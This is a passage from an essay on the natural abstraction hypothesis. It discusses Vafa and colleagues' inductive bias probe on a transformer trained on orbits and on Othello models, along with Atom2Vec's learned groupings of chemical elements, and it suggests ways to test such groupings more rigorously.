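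Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much more than planets. The force between a sun of mass $M$ and a planet of mass $m$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had progressed from Kepler to Newton.

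They used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a few new examples. It is easiest to understand for a board game, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position:

1. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model further on a small number of move sequences with these labels.
3. Record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
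4. Repeat this with many new sets of random labels.

If the model's learning follows board positions, it should predict the same label for two sequences that lead to the same position, and often different labels for sequences that lead to different positions. The second condition is necessary because a model that always predicts 1 would satisfy the first.

In the solar systems, the equivalent of a board position is a list of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. These vary continuously, so the researchers measured how well the model's answer for one input predicted its answer for another. They compared the results with those of an ideal learner given the full list. The transformer's generalisations followed the Newtonian description only weakly.

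A more direct test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further to output the force on each planet, and its outputs were poor. They then searched for an equation that described these outputs. The equation they found did not resemble Newton's law and changed depending on which solar systems they used.

Unlike a linear probe, Vafa's inductive bias probe shows which information a model uses when it learns something new. A linear probe could therefore find a category in a model that fails the inductive bias probe for that category.

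The failure does not count strongly against the natural abstraction hypothesis. In these simulations the planets did not affect each other, so each followed a nearly fixed ellipse. Any reasonably long stretch of the path is enough to work out the ellipse and the planet's timing, and once these are known, one stretch provides no further information about another. The ellipse and timing therefore form a natural latent of the path. Newton's law, by contrast, was the same in every simulation, so the transformer never had to distinguish between worlds with different laws.

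A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path, so representing it would have done little to improve the transformer's predictions, and without it the size of the force would be hard to learn. But this cannot explain the whole failure, because the way the force changes with distance can be inferred from the path.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The models tended to generalise based on which next moves were legal rather than on the full position. Two positions that allow the same moves are equivalent for predicting the next legal move, even if the boards differ. Critics of the hypothesis would expect this, since the objective helped to select the category. A defender could reply that these models were trained on narrow tasks. If that explains the results, a transformer that also had to predict tides,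 falling objects and the paths of moons should generalise more in line with Newton's laws, because fitting an ellipse to an orbit would no longer be enough.

### Looking for a category that is already known

In the tests with the periodic table, protein families and Newton's law, the researchers knew what to look for. Zhou and colleagues did not give Atom2Vec the element groups, but they used them to interpret its output. Of the 20 numbers that describe each element, they point to one that distinguishes the carbon family, one for active metals, one for active non-metals, and one that helps to identify two clusters of transition metals. They do not explain most of the others. Some may be noise, and some may separate the elements in ways that chemists have no name for.

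Finding the halogens in such a model shows that that kind of learner can find the category in the data. This result is substantial because it could easily have failed. For example, randomly exchanging the elements among the formulas should make the groups disappear. But the result does not show that the learner would single out the halogens if nobody had asked about them.

The transition metals provide a slightly better test, because the model's grouping came before the explanation. Atom2Vec divided them mainly into two clusters, which Zhou and colleagues named after their members gold and iron. They then explained the iron cluster by its members' tendency to give up two electrons. Still, elements have so many known properties that a chemist could probably find something in common among almost any set of them.

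Researchers could make this more rigorous by recording a model's groupings in advance and testing whether they predict new measurements better than the textbook groups do. They could also adapt Vafa's test to the elements by taking a network that uses Atom2Vec's vectors, giving it arbitrary labels for a few elements, and seeing how it labels the others. Thallium would be a good test case. Suppose sodium and potassium have one label and aluminium and gallium another. A network that follows the columns of the periodic table should give thallium the same label as aluminium, while one that follows how elements combine in the database might give it the same label as sodium.
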